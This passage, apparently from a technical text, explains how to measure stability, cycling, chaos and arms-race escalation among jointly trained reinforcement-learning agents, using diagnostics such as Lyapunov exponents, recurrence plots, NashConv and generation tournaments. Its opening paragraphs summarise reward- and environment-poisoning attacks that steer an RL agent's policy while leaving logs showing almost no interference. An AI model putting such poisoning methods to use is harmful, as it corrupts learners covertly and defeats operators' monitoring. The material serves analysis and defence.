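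Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues (2020), in *Policy Teaching in Reinforcement Learning via Environment Poisoning Attacks*, calculate how much interference this requires from the attacker. The minimum rises with the amount by which the target policy falls short of its alternatives. In the load game, a backup agent whose rival always runs a light load earns 3 with a light load and 5 with a heavy one. To make a light load better by 0.5, an attacker must cut the reward for a heavy load by 2.5. The attacker makes this cut only when the agent chooses a heavy load. If the agent eventually does so in only 1 per cent of hours, to explore, the average cut falls to 0.025 an hour. A log from the settled system would then show almost no interference, even though interference determines what the agent does.

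An attacker that can set rewards freely always succeeds, but one that can alter only the transitions may not. *Implicit Poisoning Attacks in Two-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Mohammadi, Nöther and colleagues, 2023) shows that the limits are tighter when the attacker can influence a learner only through the behaviour of a peer it controls. In the paper's example, the learner earns 1 for matching the peer's action, 0 for a mismatch and $r$ for doing nothing. The peer can make doing nothing the best choice by a margin $\epsilon$ only if $r\ge 0.5+\epsilon$, because the learner can always match the peer's more frequent action and earn at least 0.5 on average. In larger games, even deciding whether the peer can force a given policy is NP-hard, so no known method is efficient in every case.

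### Why the bounds are hard to check

An operator can rarely establish the quantities in these theorems for a deep network. The retraining condition requires a loss with a single, sharply curved minimum. Swapping two hidden units changes the network's weights but not its policy, so there cannot be just one best set of weights. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) avoids part of the problem by making the environment depend on the network's predictions instead of its weights. Two networks that make the same predictions then produce the same environment, even if their weights differ.

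The influence strength must also hold for every pair of policies, including those nobody has deployed. An experiment can therefore establish only a lower bound, for example that the strength is at least 0.4.

A bound may be useless even when the influence strength is known. Suppose a game has 100 states, rewards between 0 and 1, and a discount factor of 0.99. The rewards do not respond to policies, and the transitions respond with a strength of only 0.001. The formula of Sahitaj and colleagues then gives $\delta=99$, which allows for almost any loss because no policy can earn more than 100 in total. The bound is this large mostly because the formula divides twice by $1-\gamma$, which is 0.01 here.

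### Estimating influence by experiment

A local estimate is more practical. An operator can pause learning, run the current policies, then run slightly altered ones and compare the resulting environments. Dividing the shift in the environment by the change in policy gives the strength of influence for that direction of policy change. Alternating between the two sets of policies several times keeps outside changes, such as a busier week, from being mistaken for influence. Each run must also be long enough for people and other systems to react.

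The operator should measure mutual influence by altering all the agents together. In the forecasting example, raising one agent's forecast by 0.5 lowers the outcome by 0.15, which suggests a harmless influence of 0.3. Raising all four by 0.5 lowers the outcome by 0.6, which gives the true figure of 1.2. If random noise in the outcome has a standard deviation of 1, about 800 rounds at each setting would estimate this figure with a standard error of 0.1, enough to tell 1.2 from 0.9.

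The other half of the loop is how far a learner moves when its environment shifts. Retraining copies of the agent in a simulator, with and without the shift, measures this directly. Near an optimum, calculus gives a cheaper estimate. If $J(\theta,\phi)$ is the learner's expected return when its own parameters are $\theta$ and the other agent's are $\phi$, its best parameters change at the rate

$$\frac{d\theta^*}{d\phi}=-\left(\frac{\partial^2 J}{\partial\theta^2}\right)^{-1}\frac{\partial^2 J}{\partial\theta\,\partial\phi}.$$

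*Adapting to Changes in Agent Behavior via Finite-Depth Policy Sensitivity* (2026) uses this kind of sensitivity to adjust a trained policy to a new partner without learning from scratch. When two agents take turns fully re-optimising, the product of their sensitivities is the loop gain, or a matrix that serves the same purpose if the agents have many parameters. A network with a million weights has a matrix of second derivatives with a trillion entries, so for large networks the operator has to approximate that matrix or vary a few summary quantities, such as average load.

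An estimate like this holds only near the policies the operator tested. In the two-disk conflict, a best-responding test agent does not change its behavior when the backup agent's probability of using disk 1 rises from 0.40 to 0.45, but it switches entirely to the other disk when that probability rises from 0.48 to 0.52.

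## Measuring stability from training runs

When the agents are deep networks in an environment with many states, nobody can write down the slopes that determine stability. The practical alternative is to train the agents together many times and measure how their policies change.

Most teams already track the agents' rewards, but a flat reward curve does not prove that the policies have settled. In the two-disk example, suppose each agent's probability of using disk 1 swings between 0.1 and 0.9 as the agents circle the equilibrium. The backup agent's expected reward then swings between $-0.32$ and 0.32 twice per cycle and averages zero. Plotting software usually smooths the curve, and a smoothing window that covers many cycles almost entirely removes these swings. The sum of the two agents' rewards doesn't show them either, because it is zero every hour whatever the agents do.

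### Logging the runs

The operator should log all the agents' policies at the same updates, often enough to record many points in each cycle if the policies cycle. In a small game, each agent's policy is a single probability. A neural network's weights are a poor record of its policy, because networks with different weights can behave identically. The operator can instead choose a few hundred representative states in advance and record each agent's action probabilities in them. Rudd-Jones and colleagues suggest projecting such a long list onto a few dimensions to plot it, though this loses some information.

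The next step is to discard the early phase of each run, when the agents are still moving away from their starting policies. The discarded portion must extend at least until scheduled changes are over. In one set of experiments, Rudd-Jones and colleagues started with an exploration rate of 0.9 and let it decay exponentially, so an early log would mostly reflect that schedule. One check is to compute every measure separately on the third and fourth quarters of the run. If the results differ, the agents may still be drifting.

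The operator then repeats the run with different random seeds. Eight seeds are enough to estimate an average but not to rule out rare failures. If one run in ten goes wrong, there is a 43% chance that none of the eight will. The seeds used to choose settings should not be used to evaluate them. In *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025) tried 50 settings of each algorithm in each game on three seeds, then reran the best five on ten fresh seeds. This removes the advantage of settings that were lucky the first time.

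### Spread and divergence

Let $\theta_h$ be the list of all the agents' logged policy values at update $h$, and $\bar\theta$ its average over the $H$ updates that remain. Rudd-Jones and colleagues apply four diagnostics to this log. The simplest measures how widely the policies spread in the long run:

$$\Sigma=\frac{1}{H-1}\sum_{h=1}^{H}(\theta_h-\bar\theta)(\theta_h-\bar\theta)^{\top},\qquad \lVert\Sigma\rVert_F=\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}\Sigma_{ij}^2}.$$

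$\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the logged values. Its diagonal holds the variance of each value, and the other entries show which values move together. The Frobenius norm $\lVert\Sigma\rVert_F$ summarizes the matrix as one number, which is small if the policies stay near one point.

The wide circle on the two disks has a norm of about 0.11. But if every run settles perfectly, half with both probabilities at 0 and half with both at 1, the pooled runs have a norm of 0.5, the highest possible for two probabilities. The operator should therefore compute the spread within each run before comparing where the runs ended.

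For two nearly identical joint policies, $\theta_0$ and $\theta'_0$, the largest Lyapunov exponent is their long-run rate of separation:

$$\lambda=\lim_{h\to\infty}\frac{1}{h}\log\frac{\lVert\theta_h-\theta'_h\rVert}{\lVert\theta_0-\theta'_0\rVert}.$$

Rudd-Jones and colleagues interpret a negative Lyapunov exponent as a sign of a noisy fixed point, a value near zero as a sign of a cycle, and a positive value as a sign of chaos. They estimate the exponent from the log of a single training run. For each logged policy, they find the most similar policy from a different part of the run, follow both forward, and record the distance between them after $z$ steps. The estimate is the slope of the average logarithm of the distance against $z$. The two policies must be some minimum time apart, because consecutive policies are similar anyway.

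This method almost never gives a negative value once the agents have stopped drifting. It picks the closest pairs in the log, so on average they cannot get closer. For a noisy fixed point, the estimate will be about zero or, at short range, positive. An estimate of zero is therefore consistent with both settling and cycling.

### Recurrence and dimension

A recurrence plot is a square grid with time on both axes. It has a mark at $(i,j)$ if the policies at those two times were close:

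$$R_{ij}=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } \lVert\theta_i-\theta_j\rVert\le\varepsilon,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

If the agents repeat the same loop every 200 updates, the plot shows long diagonal lines 200 updates apart. Chaos gives shorter, broken diagonals because two similar stretches of history soon diverge. Pure noise leaves mostly isolated points. One summary measure, called determinism, is the share of points that lie on diagonals of at least some minimum length. *Dynamics, Complexity and Time Series Analysis* (2026) describes both random and chaotic processes as giving few or short diagonals, so a low determinism value could indicate either.

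A high share is ambiguous too. In *How to avoid potential pitfalls in recurrence plot based data analysis*, Marwan (2010) gives the example of a random process that scores 0.6, in which each value depends partly on the previous three. A standard chaotic system scores about 0.94, almost the same as it does with settings that make it periodic. Marwan concludes that people can identify only periodic motion and pure noise by eye with some certainty.

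The plot also depends on $\varepsilon$, which Rudd-Jones and colleagues adjust until a target share of the grid, such as 8 per cent, has marks. With this method, a pair that has settled to within a thousandth can produce as busy a plot as a pair that swings across its whole range. A second plot with a fixed threshold, such as 0.05 in probability, avoids this because marks fill the entire grid when the agents have settled.

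The correlation dimension describes the shape that the policies trace out. It starts from the share of pairs among $N$ logged points that lie within a distance $r$ of each other:

$$C(r)=\frac{2}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i<j}\mathbf{1}\{\lVert\Theta_i-\Theta_j\rVert<r\},\qquad C(r)\propto r^{D_2}.$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}$ is 1 when a pair meets the condition and 0 otherwise. Each $\Theta_i$ combines several logged values taken a fixed time apart, which helps reveal motion that a single value would hide. On a loop, doubling a small $r$ doubles the number of pairs within $r$, so $D_2=1$. On a filled disc, it quadruples the number, so $D_2=2$. At a fixed point, every pair is within any $r$, so the number stays the same and $D_2=0$. Rudd-Jones and colleagues treat a non-integer value above 1 as a sign of chaos, because chaotic paths often trace out fractal shapes.

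Noise complicates this reading because a noisy fixed point looks like a filled cloud at distances smaller than the noise. The cloud's dimension rises as $\Theta_i$ includes more values. At larger distances, all pairs count as neighbours and the slope is zero. A line fitted across both ranges has a slope between the two.

### Results in five environments

Rudd-Jones and colleagues trained independent deep Q-learners, which replace the table in Q-learning with a neural network, in five environments. Four were single-state games, namely the Prisoner's Dilemma, Matching Pennies, Stag Hunt and Chicken. In Stag Hunt, two agents gain most by coordinating on the riskier of two options, and in Chicken, mutual aggression is the worst outcome. The fifth environment, Simple Spread, has many states, and its three agents move through a shared space and must each cover a different landmark without colliding.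 The ranges below are 95 per cent confidence intervals over eight seeds.

| Environment | Correlation dimension | Largest exponent | Covariance norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching Pennies | 1.154 ± 0.075 | 0.039 ± 0.002 | 2.351 ± 0.103 |
| Simple Spread | 0.441 ± 0.064 | about 0 | 0.956 ± 0.015 |
| Stag Hunt | 0.628 ± 0.050 | about 0 | 0.553 ± 0.068 |
| Chicken | 0.760 ± 0.034 | about 0 | 0.118 ± 0.022 |
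| Prisoner's Dilemma | 0.438 ± 0.042 | about 0 | 0.102 ± 0.041 |

Matching Pennies and the Prisoner's Dilemma differ clearly on every measure. In Matching Pennies, the spread is 23 times as large, neighbouring paths separate, and the policies trace a shape slightly more complicated than a loop. This fits the theory that learners are drawn to the equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma but circle it in Matching Pennies.

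The smaller differences are harder to interpret. Two action probabilities cannot have a covariance norm above 0.5, so at least the figures for Matching Pennies and Stag Hunt must be in other units, such as the networks' estimates of reward. Those estimates depend on the size of the payoffs, so differences in spread between games partly reflect differences in payoffs. The dimensions for the Prisoner's Dilemma (0.438) and Simple Spread (0.441) are nearly identical, but Rudd-Jones and colleagues interpret the first as approximately zero, and hence a fixed point, and the second as a cycle sustained by noise. The dimensions do not support this distinction, though the larger spread in Simple Spread may.

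Rudd-Jones and colleagues also varied two settings in Matching Pennies, and report that raising the discount factor towards 1 suppresses cycling. In a game with one state, the future is worth the same whichever action the agent takes, so the discount factor does not change which action is better and must affect cycling through the learning algorithm. Geng and colleagues studied a two-state version of the game, which became chaotic as the discount factor rose, so an operator cannot assume that raising it will have the same effect in another system.

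Agents that no longer explored at the end of training reportedly converged to a fixed point. A little exploration produced cycles, and a lot blurred them. The measurements don't fully support the claim of convergence, because a fixed point has dimension zero and the plotted dimension stays above 0.4 at every exploration rate.

The recurrence plots make the effect of the discount factor harder to interpret. With little exploration, the plot shows a clear limit cycle at a discount factor of 0.99 and is more diffuse at 0.5. Raising the discount factor may therefore have made the cycle more regular without removing it. With more exploration, Rudd-Jones and colleagues see the beginnings of chaos at 0.99 and almost pure noise at 0.5.

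### Cycle or chaos?

Rudd-Jones and colleagues call the behaviour in Matching Pennies cyclical, but by their own rules two of the four diagnostics indicate chaos. The exponent is positive, and its confidence interval excludes zero. The dimension is not a whole number, and its interval (1.08 to 1.23) lies above 1. Only the recurrence plot, with its evenly spaced diagonals, indicates a cycle. The fourth diagnostic, a large spread, is compatible with either.

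Two agents with two actions each cannot behave chaotically under the replicator equation, but this does not settle whether deep Q-learners can, because their thousands of weights and stored past experience give the system many more dimensions.

Noise could explain the positive exponent. Bradley and Kantz (2015), in *Nonlinear time-series analysis revisited*, point out that in a system driven by noise, nearby paths at first drift apart like random walkers, so the distance between them grows with the square root of time rather than exponentially. Between 5 and 25 steps, the logarithm of such a distance rises by 0.80, or 0.04 per step. This nearly equals the value for Matching Pennies, although the system need not amplify small differences. A different range of steps would give a different number, and Rudd-Jones and colleagues do not report the range they used. Noise also thickens a loop, which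 can push its dimension above 1.

The narrow confidence intervals do not rule this out, because they reflect how much the eight runs differ, and a bias in the method would affect all eight in the same way. The recurrence plot and the theory of this game make a noisy cycle more likely, but weak chaos is still consistent with the published numbers.

### Checks on a single log

A quick first check is to look at the whole curve of log distance against time. According to *Interdisciplinary application of nonlinear time series methods*, its slope can be taken as an exponent only if the curve is reasonably straight over a range of distances. For exponential growth, the curve is straight until the distance approaches the size of the whole pattern, whereas for a random walk it bends from the start. In the work's example of intervals between human heartbeats, nearby paths separate quickly, but the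 slope depends too much on the scale to be useful. *A simple method for detecting chaos in nature* (Toker, Sommer and D'Esposito, 2020) later classified heart rate variability as mainly random, although some researchers had proposed that it was chaotic.

Longer runs show whether the pattern is still changing. In the expanding cycles that Rudd-Jones and colleagues saw in some Matching Pennies runs, for example, the spread would be larger in the second half of the log. Longer runs also supply more data, and the dimension estimate needs a lot of it. Bradley and Kantz cite a suggested minimum of $42^{D_2}$ points, which is 42 for a loop, about 74,000 for a three-dimensional shape and about 130 million for a five-dimensional one. The recurrence plots of Rudd-Jones and colleagues cover about 14,000 time steps, enough by this rule for a dimension of about 2.5. Bradley and Kantz consider exponents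 less reliable than dimensions because the exponent estimates often change sharply with the analyst's choices.

An analyst can use surrogate data to test whether a simpler process could have produced the same measurement. The analyst generates artificial logs from the simpler process that share some properties of the real log, then computes the same measure on each. If the real log gives a higher exponent than each of 19 surrogates, the chance of that under the simpler process is 1 in 20.

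The usual surrogates keep the strength of each frequency in the log and scramble the timing. They represent noise with a memory, so a noisy limit cycle may fail the test without being chaotic. A better comparison for Matching Pennies is the pseudo-periodic surrogate, which Small (2007), in *Estimating the distribution of dynamic invariants*, describes. The algorithm starts at a random point $w_1$ of the log. At each step it picks a logged point $z_j$ near its current position $w_i$, with probability proportional to

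$$e^{-\lVert w_i-z_j\rVert/\rho},$$

and moves to the point that followed $z_j$ in the real log. The result goes round the same loop but jumps at random between neighbouring turns. With a suitable radius $\rho$, the jumps erase the fine structure that chaos would leave and keep the loop. If the surrogates' exponents are also around 0.039, the exponent is no evidence of chaos.

Surrogates are stationary by construction, so a log may differ from them only because the agents were still drifting. Automated tests can also fail when noise affects the motion itself and not just the measurement, as it does with learning agents. Toker and colleagues built a procedure that uses surrogates to screen out random processes and then tests for chaos. It was nearly perfect on most systems, but on one noise-driven system it gave the right answer in only 55 of 100 cases, and in 3 of 100 when they added a little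 measurement noise.

### Paired runs with shared randomness

These difficulties come mostly from having only one history to analyse, as with a patient's heartbeat. An operator with a simulator can do better because, as Toker and colleagues note, one can test a simulated system for chaos simply by running it several times from slightly different starting points.

To measure stability in learning agents, the operator saves the complete state of a run after the early phase, including the networks, any stored experience and the state of the optimiser. The operator then makes two copies, changes one very slightly and continues both with the same random numbers for exploration, the environment and the choice of training data. Each of these uses needs its own sequence of random numbers, indexed by time step. Otherwise, one extra draw in one copy shifts every later draw, and the copies no longer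 share the same random numbers.

If the two sets of policies come back together, the system is stable, even if each run looks noisy on its own. If they stay a constant distance apart on average, the agents are probably cycling, with one copy slightly ahead of the other. If the distance grows by a steady percentage until the copies are no more alike than two unrelated runs, the system is chaotic. Unlike the single-log method, this one can give a negative exponent, because the shared noise largely cancels out.

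The operator should average over many pairs of copies. If two copies choose disk 1 with probabilities that differ by 0.001, the same random number leads them to different actions only about once in a thousand choices. The distance between them therefore changes smoothly until their actions differ, and then jumps.

A further control is necessary because neural networks can diverge even without a second agent. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of image classifiers with identical randomness and found that changing one weight at the start produced substantially different networks. The same change had much less effect when made 0.5 per cent of the way through training. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports that multiplying a single weight by 1.001 early in training led two networks to disagree on 5.14 per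 cent of cases, compared with 5.19 per cent for networks with entirely different seeds.

To separate this effect from interference, the operator can freeze the test agent's policy and repeat the paired runs with only the backup agent learning. If the copies diverge just as fast, the divergence comes from network training rather than the interaction. Kwok and colleagues also found that the distance between their networks did not grow exponentially, which is another reason to examine the whole curve before reporting an exponent.

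### How much the agents could still gain

None of these measures shows whether the policies are any good for the agents that use them. Game theorists measure this by how much each agent could gain by switching to its best response while the others stayed the same. The sum of these gains is NashConv:

$$\text{NashConv}(\pi)=\sum_i\Big(\max_{\tilde\pi^i}U^i(\tilde\pi^i,\pi^{-i})-U^i(\pi)\Big).$$

Here $\pi^{-i}$ stands for the policies of all agents except $i$. NashConv is zero if and only if the policies form a Nash equilibrium. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) defines exploitability as NashConv divided by the number of players.

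Suppose one player in Matching Pennies plays heads 70 per cent of the time and the other mixes evenly. The first cannot gain by changing strategy, because heads and tails both earn 0 on average against an even mix. The second can earn $0.7-0.3=0.4$ by always choosing the side that beats heads. NashConv is therefore 0.4, and exploitability is 0.2.

NashConv reveals the circling that the smoothed reward curve hid. If the two agents use disk 1 with probabilities $\tfrac12+x$ and $\tfrac12+y$, NashConv is $2|x|+2|y|$. On the wide circle it varies between 0.8 and 1.13, even though each agent's average reward is the same as at equilibrium, where NashConv is zero.

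NashConv can be low when the outcome is poor. In the load game, it is 0 when both agents run heavy loads and earn 1 each. It reaches its maximum of 4 when both run light loads and earn 3 each, because each agent could gain 2 by switching alone. A training team that selected policies for low exploitability would therefore select mutual obstruction. NashConv is also calculated by changing one agent's policy while holding the others fixed, so it does not predict what an agent would gain in a live system where the others keep learning.

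#### Large games

Computing NashConv exactly requires finding each agent's best response, which means working through every situation that could arise. Timbers and colleagues describe this as barely feasible for a two-player form of poker with about $10^{14}$ decision points and infeasible for one with about $10^{160}$. Better software has made exact computation practical in medium-sized games. Rudolph and colleagues released programs for five games in which the players have between 6 and 27 million distinct information states (situations as a player sees them). Each calculation takes roughly 30 to 90 seconds on ordinary hardware.

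For larger systems, the operator can freeze all agents but one and train a new learner to replace that one. The frozen agents form a fixed environment, so ordinary reinforcement learning applies. The new learner's gain over the old one is a lower bound on what a true best response would gain.

The bound can be far below the true value. Timbers and colleagues tested their learned best response in a simplified poker game against simple policies whose weaknesses they could calculate exactly. It achieved 98.9 per cent of the possible gain against a player that acts at random, but only 69 per cent against one that always calls. An older method with hand-written poker rules achieved 99.1 per cent against the caller but only 64.6 per cent against the random player. Running several different attackers and keeping the largest gain is therefore safer than relying on one. If none of them finds a gain,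 the policies may be close to equilibrium or the attackers may be too weak.

Timbers and colleagues also suggest recording how much training an attacker needs. A chess program with one obscure losing line and a program that always resigns are formally equally exploitable, but an attacker needs almost no training to beat the second.

### Reading the measures together

No single measure distinguishes all the patterns. The table assumes that the log excludes the early phase and that its two halves agree. The second column refers to paired runs with shared randomness. The recurrence plots use a fixed threshold.

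| Pattern | Spread within each run | Distance between paired runs | Recurrence plot | Correlation dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settling | Small; if the runs end in different places, there are several fixed points | Shrinks | Almost completely filled | Near 0 at distances larger than the noise |
| Cycling | Large | Stays about constant | Long, evenly spaced diagonals | About 1, or slightly more with noise |
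| Chaos | Large | Grows by a steady percentage, then levels off | Short, broken diagonals | Usually above 1 and not a whole number; stops rising as more past values are included |
| Noise | Falls when each update uses more data | Shrinks or stays about constant | Mostly isolated points | Keeps rising as more past values are included |

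## Measuring escalation and identifying an arms race

Spread, recurrence and the other diagnostics measure how the agents' policies change during training. They do not show whether the agents obstruct each other more over time, or whether each agent develops new strategies in response to its rival's latest one.

### Cost, rise and dependence

A log of the agents' loads can show a rise, but the rise is escalation only if it does harm and each agent's increase drives the other's. The operator should measure the harm directly, for example by recording how many minutes backup jobs delay each test run. The number of processes an agent starts is easier to log, but it also goes up when the agent has more work.

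The operator then needs to run the same agents on the same jobs on two separate servers, so that they cannot interfere with each other. Each server should have half the capacity of the shared one, because otherwise the extra hardware will account for part of the difference. In the effort example from the discussion of Richardson's equations, an agent on its own settles at effort 1 and earns 0.5. Two agents that share a server and react to each other with strength 0.5 settle at effort 2 and earn $-4$ each. Interference therefore accounts for half of each agent's effort and reduces what each earns by 4.5.

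This comparison does not show why the efforts rose. Each agent may have learned separately that more effort improves its results, or both may be responding to a busier month. To test whether the backup agent is responding to the test agent's rising effort, the operator saves the shared run at an early point and continues it twice, once with both agents learning and once with the test agent's effort frozen at its current level. The table gives the backup agent's effort at time 20 when both agents start from zero.

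| Run | Reaction strength 0.5 | Reaction strength 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Interference impossible | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Test agent frozen from time 1 | 1.39 | 2.33 |
| Both agents learning | 2.00 | 268 |

In the right-hand column, nearly all of the rise disappears when the test agent stops responding. The operator should then repeat the test with the backup agent frozen. If the backup agent's load depends on the test agent's but not the other way round, the backup agent is following the test agent and the two are not escalating.

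Freezing an agent's policy reveals only the part of the rise that depends on further learning, because a policy that no longer learns can still react, as the two booksellers' fixed pricing rules did. Replaying a recording of the agent's earlier actions removes its reactions as well. Language-model agents in war games need the replay test, because their weights usually stay fixed while they respond to each other's moves.

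### Nudging one agent

Freezing shows whether the agents drive each other, and nudging one of them shows how strongly. Suppose both agents have settled at effort 2, each with reaction strength 0.5. The operator raises the backup agent's effort to 3 and holds it there, and the test agent settles at 2.5. The operator then holds the test agent at 2.5 and releases the backup agent, which settles at 2.25. A nudge of 1 has left the backup agent 0.25 above its original effort, so the loop gain is 0.25.

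Lasting outside pressure has a larger effect. If the operator starts giving the backup agent 1 more unit of reward for each unit of effort, its effort rises by 1.33 units if the test agent can respond, but by only 1 unit if the test agent is frozen.

Holding one agent fixed at a time also works when the loop gain is above 1. If both agents have a reaction strength of 1.2, each still settles while the other is held fixed, so the operator can measure the two responses and multiply them to get a loop gain of 1.44 without letting the pair escalate. This method is also quicker when the loop gain is near 1, because two free agents then take a long time to settle. An operator who measured them too early would record too small a response.

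Measurement error matters most when the loop gain is close to 1. If each response is measured at 0.9 with a standard error of 0.1, the loop gain is 0.81 with a standard error of about 0.13, so the true value could still be above 1. Using nudges in both directions also helps, because an agent already at the machine's capacity cannot respond to an upward nudge.

### Aggression in the Gathering game

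*Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) describes the best-known early experiment on learned aggression, which placed two independent deep Q-learners in a grid world called Gathering. An agent earns a reward of 1 for each apple it collects, and the apple grows back after a delay. Each agent can also fire a beam straight ahead, and an agent that takes two hits leaves the game for a set number of frames. Firing earns no reward, so an agent benefits from it only by having the apples to itself while the other agent is out of the game.

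The experimenters varied how long apples took to reappear and how long a hit removed an agent. They trained agents for 40 million steps in each setting and counted how often the agents fired while both agents were in play. Agents became highly aggressive when apples were scarce or a hit removed the rival for a long time, and were less aggressive when apples were plentiful or removal was brief. Most of these differences appeared early in training and persisted. When the firing rate did change with learning, it almost always rose.

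These results show that interference rose, but not that the agents escalated in response to each other. Leibo and colleagues also paired peaceful policies with aggressive ones and averaged the rewards into two-by-two tables. Most of the tables that described a social dilemma were Prisoner's Dilemmas, in which aggression earns an agent more reward whatever its rival does. An agent would therefore probably learn to fire even if its rival were peaceful and frozen. The differences also appeared early, which is further evidence against escalation because a long mutual increase would have taken longer to show. A freeze test would settle whether the agents escalated, but the experiment did not include one.

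The firing rate also measures attempts rather than harm, and exploration alone produces some of those attempts. The agents had eight actions and still acted at random in 10 per cent of steps at the end of training, so an agent that never chose to fire would still have fired in about 1.25 per cent of steps. This rate would have been higher earlier in training, when the agents explored more. The number of apples lost to removal would be a better measure of harm.

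The agents' settings also affected how often they fired. Agents that gave more weight to future rewards fired more, presumably because removing a rival pays off only later. Those that learned from a larger store of past experience fired less, which Leibo and colleagues attribute to extra experience helping agents dodge more than it helps them aim. Larger networks made agents more aggressive, because hitting a moving rival is harder to learn than picking apples. In a second game, Wolfpack, where two wolves earn more by catching prey together, larger networks made agents more cooperative, because hunting together is harder to learn than hunting alone. An operator who upgrades an agent's network should therefore measure interference again, since it could rise or fall.

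Later researchers adapted Gathering to other questions. *Iterative Empirical Game Solving via Single Policy Best Response* (2021) uses a version in which apples grow back faster when other apples are nearby, so harvesting too much hurts everyone. One map packs all the apples into a central grove, which forces two agents to interact, and a larger map spreads the apples over many groves. Comparing two such maps gives an approximate control when removing the interfering action would change the task too much.

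### When one agent yields

Mutual interference does not always lead both agents to escalate. Reddi and Vinnicombe (2025), in *Deep Learning Agents Trained for Avoidance Behave Like Hawks and Doves*, trained two deep Q-networks to cross a 64-by-64 grid from one edge to the opposite one. Each agent received a reward for arriving, a large penalty for colliding or leaving the grid on the wrong side, and a small penalty for every frame it took. The agents met head-on in one set-up and crossed paths at right angles in the other.

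The two agents had the same task and symmetric starting positions, but they did not learn to share the detour. One learned to go straight to its target, while the other learned to step aside in the head-on case and wait in the crossing case. Which agent became aggressive depended on which happened to find the reward first.

Reddi and Vinnicombe explain this with the game of Hawks and Doves. An agent earns the most by going straight while the other avoids it, somewhat less by avoiding, and the least when both go straight and collide. Once one agent goes straight and the other avoids it, neither can gain by changing only its own strategy. Richardson's equations produce the same split when each side backs off under pressure and the loop gain is above 1.

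A count of collisions would miss this interference, because the agents no longer collide once they have settled. The total delay would also look small. Only a log of each agent's delay would show that one agent bears all of it. The arrangement may be fragile, because if an operator replaced the yielding agent with an aggressive one from another run, both would go straight and collide. Reddi and Vinnicombe illustrate the two outcomes but do not report how many training runs produced them, so the study shows that such a split can happen but not how often.

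### What makes an arms race

*Arms races between and within species* (Dawkins and Krebs, 1979) gave the standard definition of an arms race. An adaptation in one lineage, such as predators, may change the selection pressure on another, such as their prey, and lead to a counter-adaptation. If this happens in both directions, a runaway escalation may result. For learning agents, reward takes the place of natural selection. A test for an arms race must therefore show that each side's new strategy is a response to the other's last one, not only that both sides keep changing.

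Dawkins and Krebs describe four possible outcomes of an arms race. One lineage may drive the other to extinction. One may reach its optimum and so prevent the other from reaching its own. Both may reach a mutual local optimum, as flowers and bees have, where no small change would help either. Or the race may cycle continuously without reaching a stable end. On the server, extinction would correspond to a test agent that can no longer run anything, and continuous cycling to the endless chase between the two disks.

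In computer experiments, an arms race can stall when one side gets so far ahead that all of its opponents lose equally badly. Selection then no longer favours the better opponents over the worse, so nothing guides the losing side towards a counter-strategy, even if one exists. Cartlidge and Bullock (2004), in *Unpicking Tartan CIAO Plots*, call this disengagement. It is easy to mistake for the end of the race, so an operator who sees one agent stop improving should train it for a while against weaker versions of its rival before concluding that the race is over.

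One side may also be under more pressure to adapt than the other. A lineage under strong selection may out-evolve one under weak selection, which Dawkins and Krebs call the life-dinner principle because the prey is running for its life and the predator only for its dinner. Similarly, an agent that loses its whole reward to interference gets a much clearer learning signal than a rival that loses a few per cent.

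### Why scores against current rivals mislead

Plotting each side's success against its current opponent does not show whether a race is under way, because the opponent changes too. A wolf that catches the same share of deer as its ancestors did may be no faster than they were, or both species may have become much faster. Biologists call the second case the Red Queen effect, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who must keep running to stay in the same place.

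A rising score is also unreliable evidence of an arms race. Simione and Nolfi (2019), in *Long-Term Progress and Behavior Complexification in Competitive Co-Evolution*, note that one side's success can rise because that side has improved or because its opponent has got worse. For the same reason, Sun, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *MatrixWorld*, warn that a predator's average capture rate need not increase during an arms race.

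Ratings that chain matches together can show a large improvement where there has been none. Suppose a program plays rock in its first generation, paper in its second, scissors in its third and rock again in its fourth, and each generation wins 90 per cent of its games against the one before. In the Elo system, which chess federations use, a 90 per cent score corresponds to a lead of about 382 points. If only neighbouring generations play each other, the fourth generation is rated about 1,145 points above the first, even though both play the same strategy.

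### Tournaments between generations

Dave Cliff and Geoffrey Miller proposed a better test in 1995. The experimenter saves the best individual from every generation and, after the run, plays each against the opponents from all earlier generations. The results for the rock-paper-scissors program are as follows.

| | Against generation 1 (rock) | Against generation 2 (paper) | Against generation 3 (scissors) |
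|---|---|---|---|
| **Generation 2 (paper)** | Win | | |
| **Generation 3 (scissors)** | Loss | Win | |
| **Generation 4 (rock)** | Draw | Loss | Win |

The matches between neighbouring generations, on the diagonal, are all wins, and the program's developer would see only these during training. Away from the diagonal, the fourth generation loses to the second and the third loses to the first. If the program had been building on its earlier strategies, every cell would be a win.

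With two sides, such as hiders and seekers, the same table shows how each generation of one side does against past generations of the other. A later version, the master tournament, also includes future opponents. Filling in the whole table takes many matches when runs are long. In *Analysing co-evolution among artificial 3D creatures*, Miconi and Channon evolved two populations of simulated creatures for 500 generations to fight over a cube. They sampled about every tenth generation, which cut the number of matches by a factor of 100. Sampling this way misses brief events but still shows long-term trends.

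Miconi and Channon look in the table for breakdowns, in which a champion loses to an opponent that its ancestor could beat. The lineage may recover from a short breakdown, but a long one means that it has lost an ability. Similar neighbouring columns can indicate that a population is changing little. In one run, one population's champions had almost the same record of wins and losses from about the 120th generation on, which suggests that evolution had settled on one type of creature and was making only small adjustments.

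Real tables are often hard to interpret. Regular cycling should produce diagonal bands of wins and losses, and Cartlidge and Bullock got such bands from two populations of 20 rock-paper-scissors players, which completed a cycle about every 40 generations. But none of the 22 published plots they found had regular bands. Eight showed progress, four showed none, and ten had an irregular patchwork that they compare to tartan. Irregular cycling and random drift from one strategy to another both produce this pattern.

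To tell these apart, Cartlidge and Bullock recommend adding evidence specific to the game. In their experiment, they marked every generation in which one population's best player mostly chose paper or the other's mostly chose rock. If one event keeps following the other, the populations are responding to each other. On the server, the operator could log when the test agent starts switching disks halfway through a run and when the backup agent starts predicting the switch. A freeze test can then confirm the link, since the backup agent should not learn to predict switches if the test agent never makes them.

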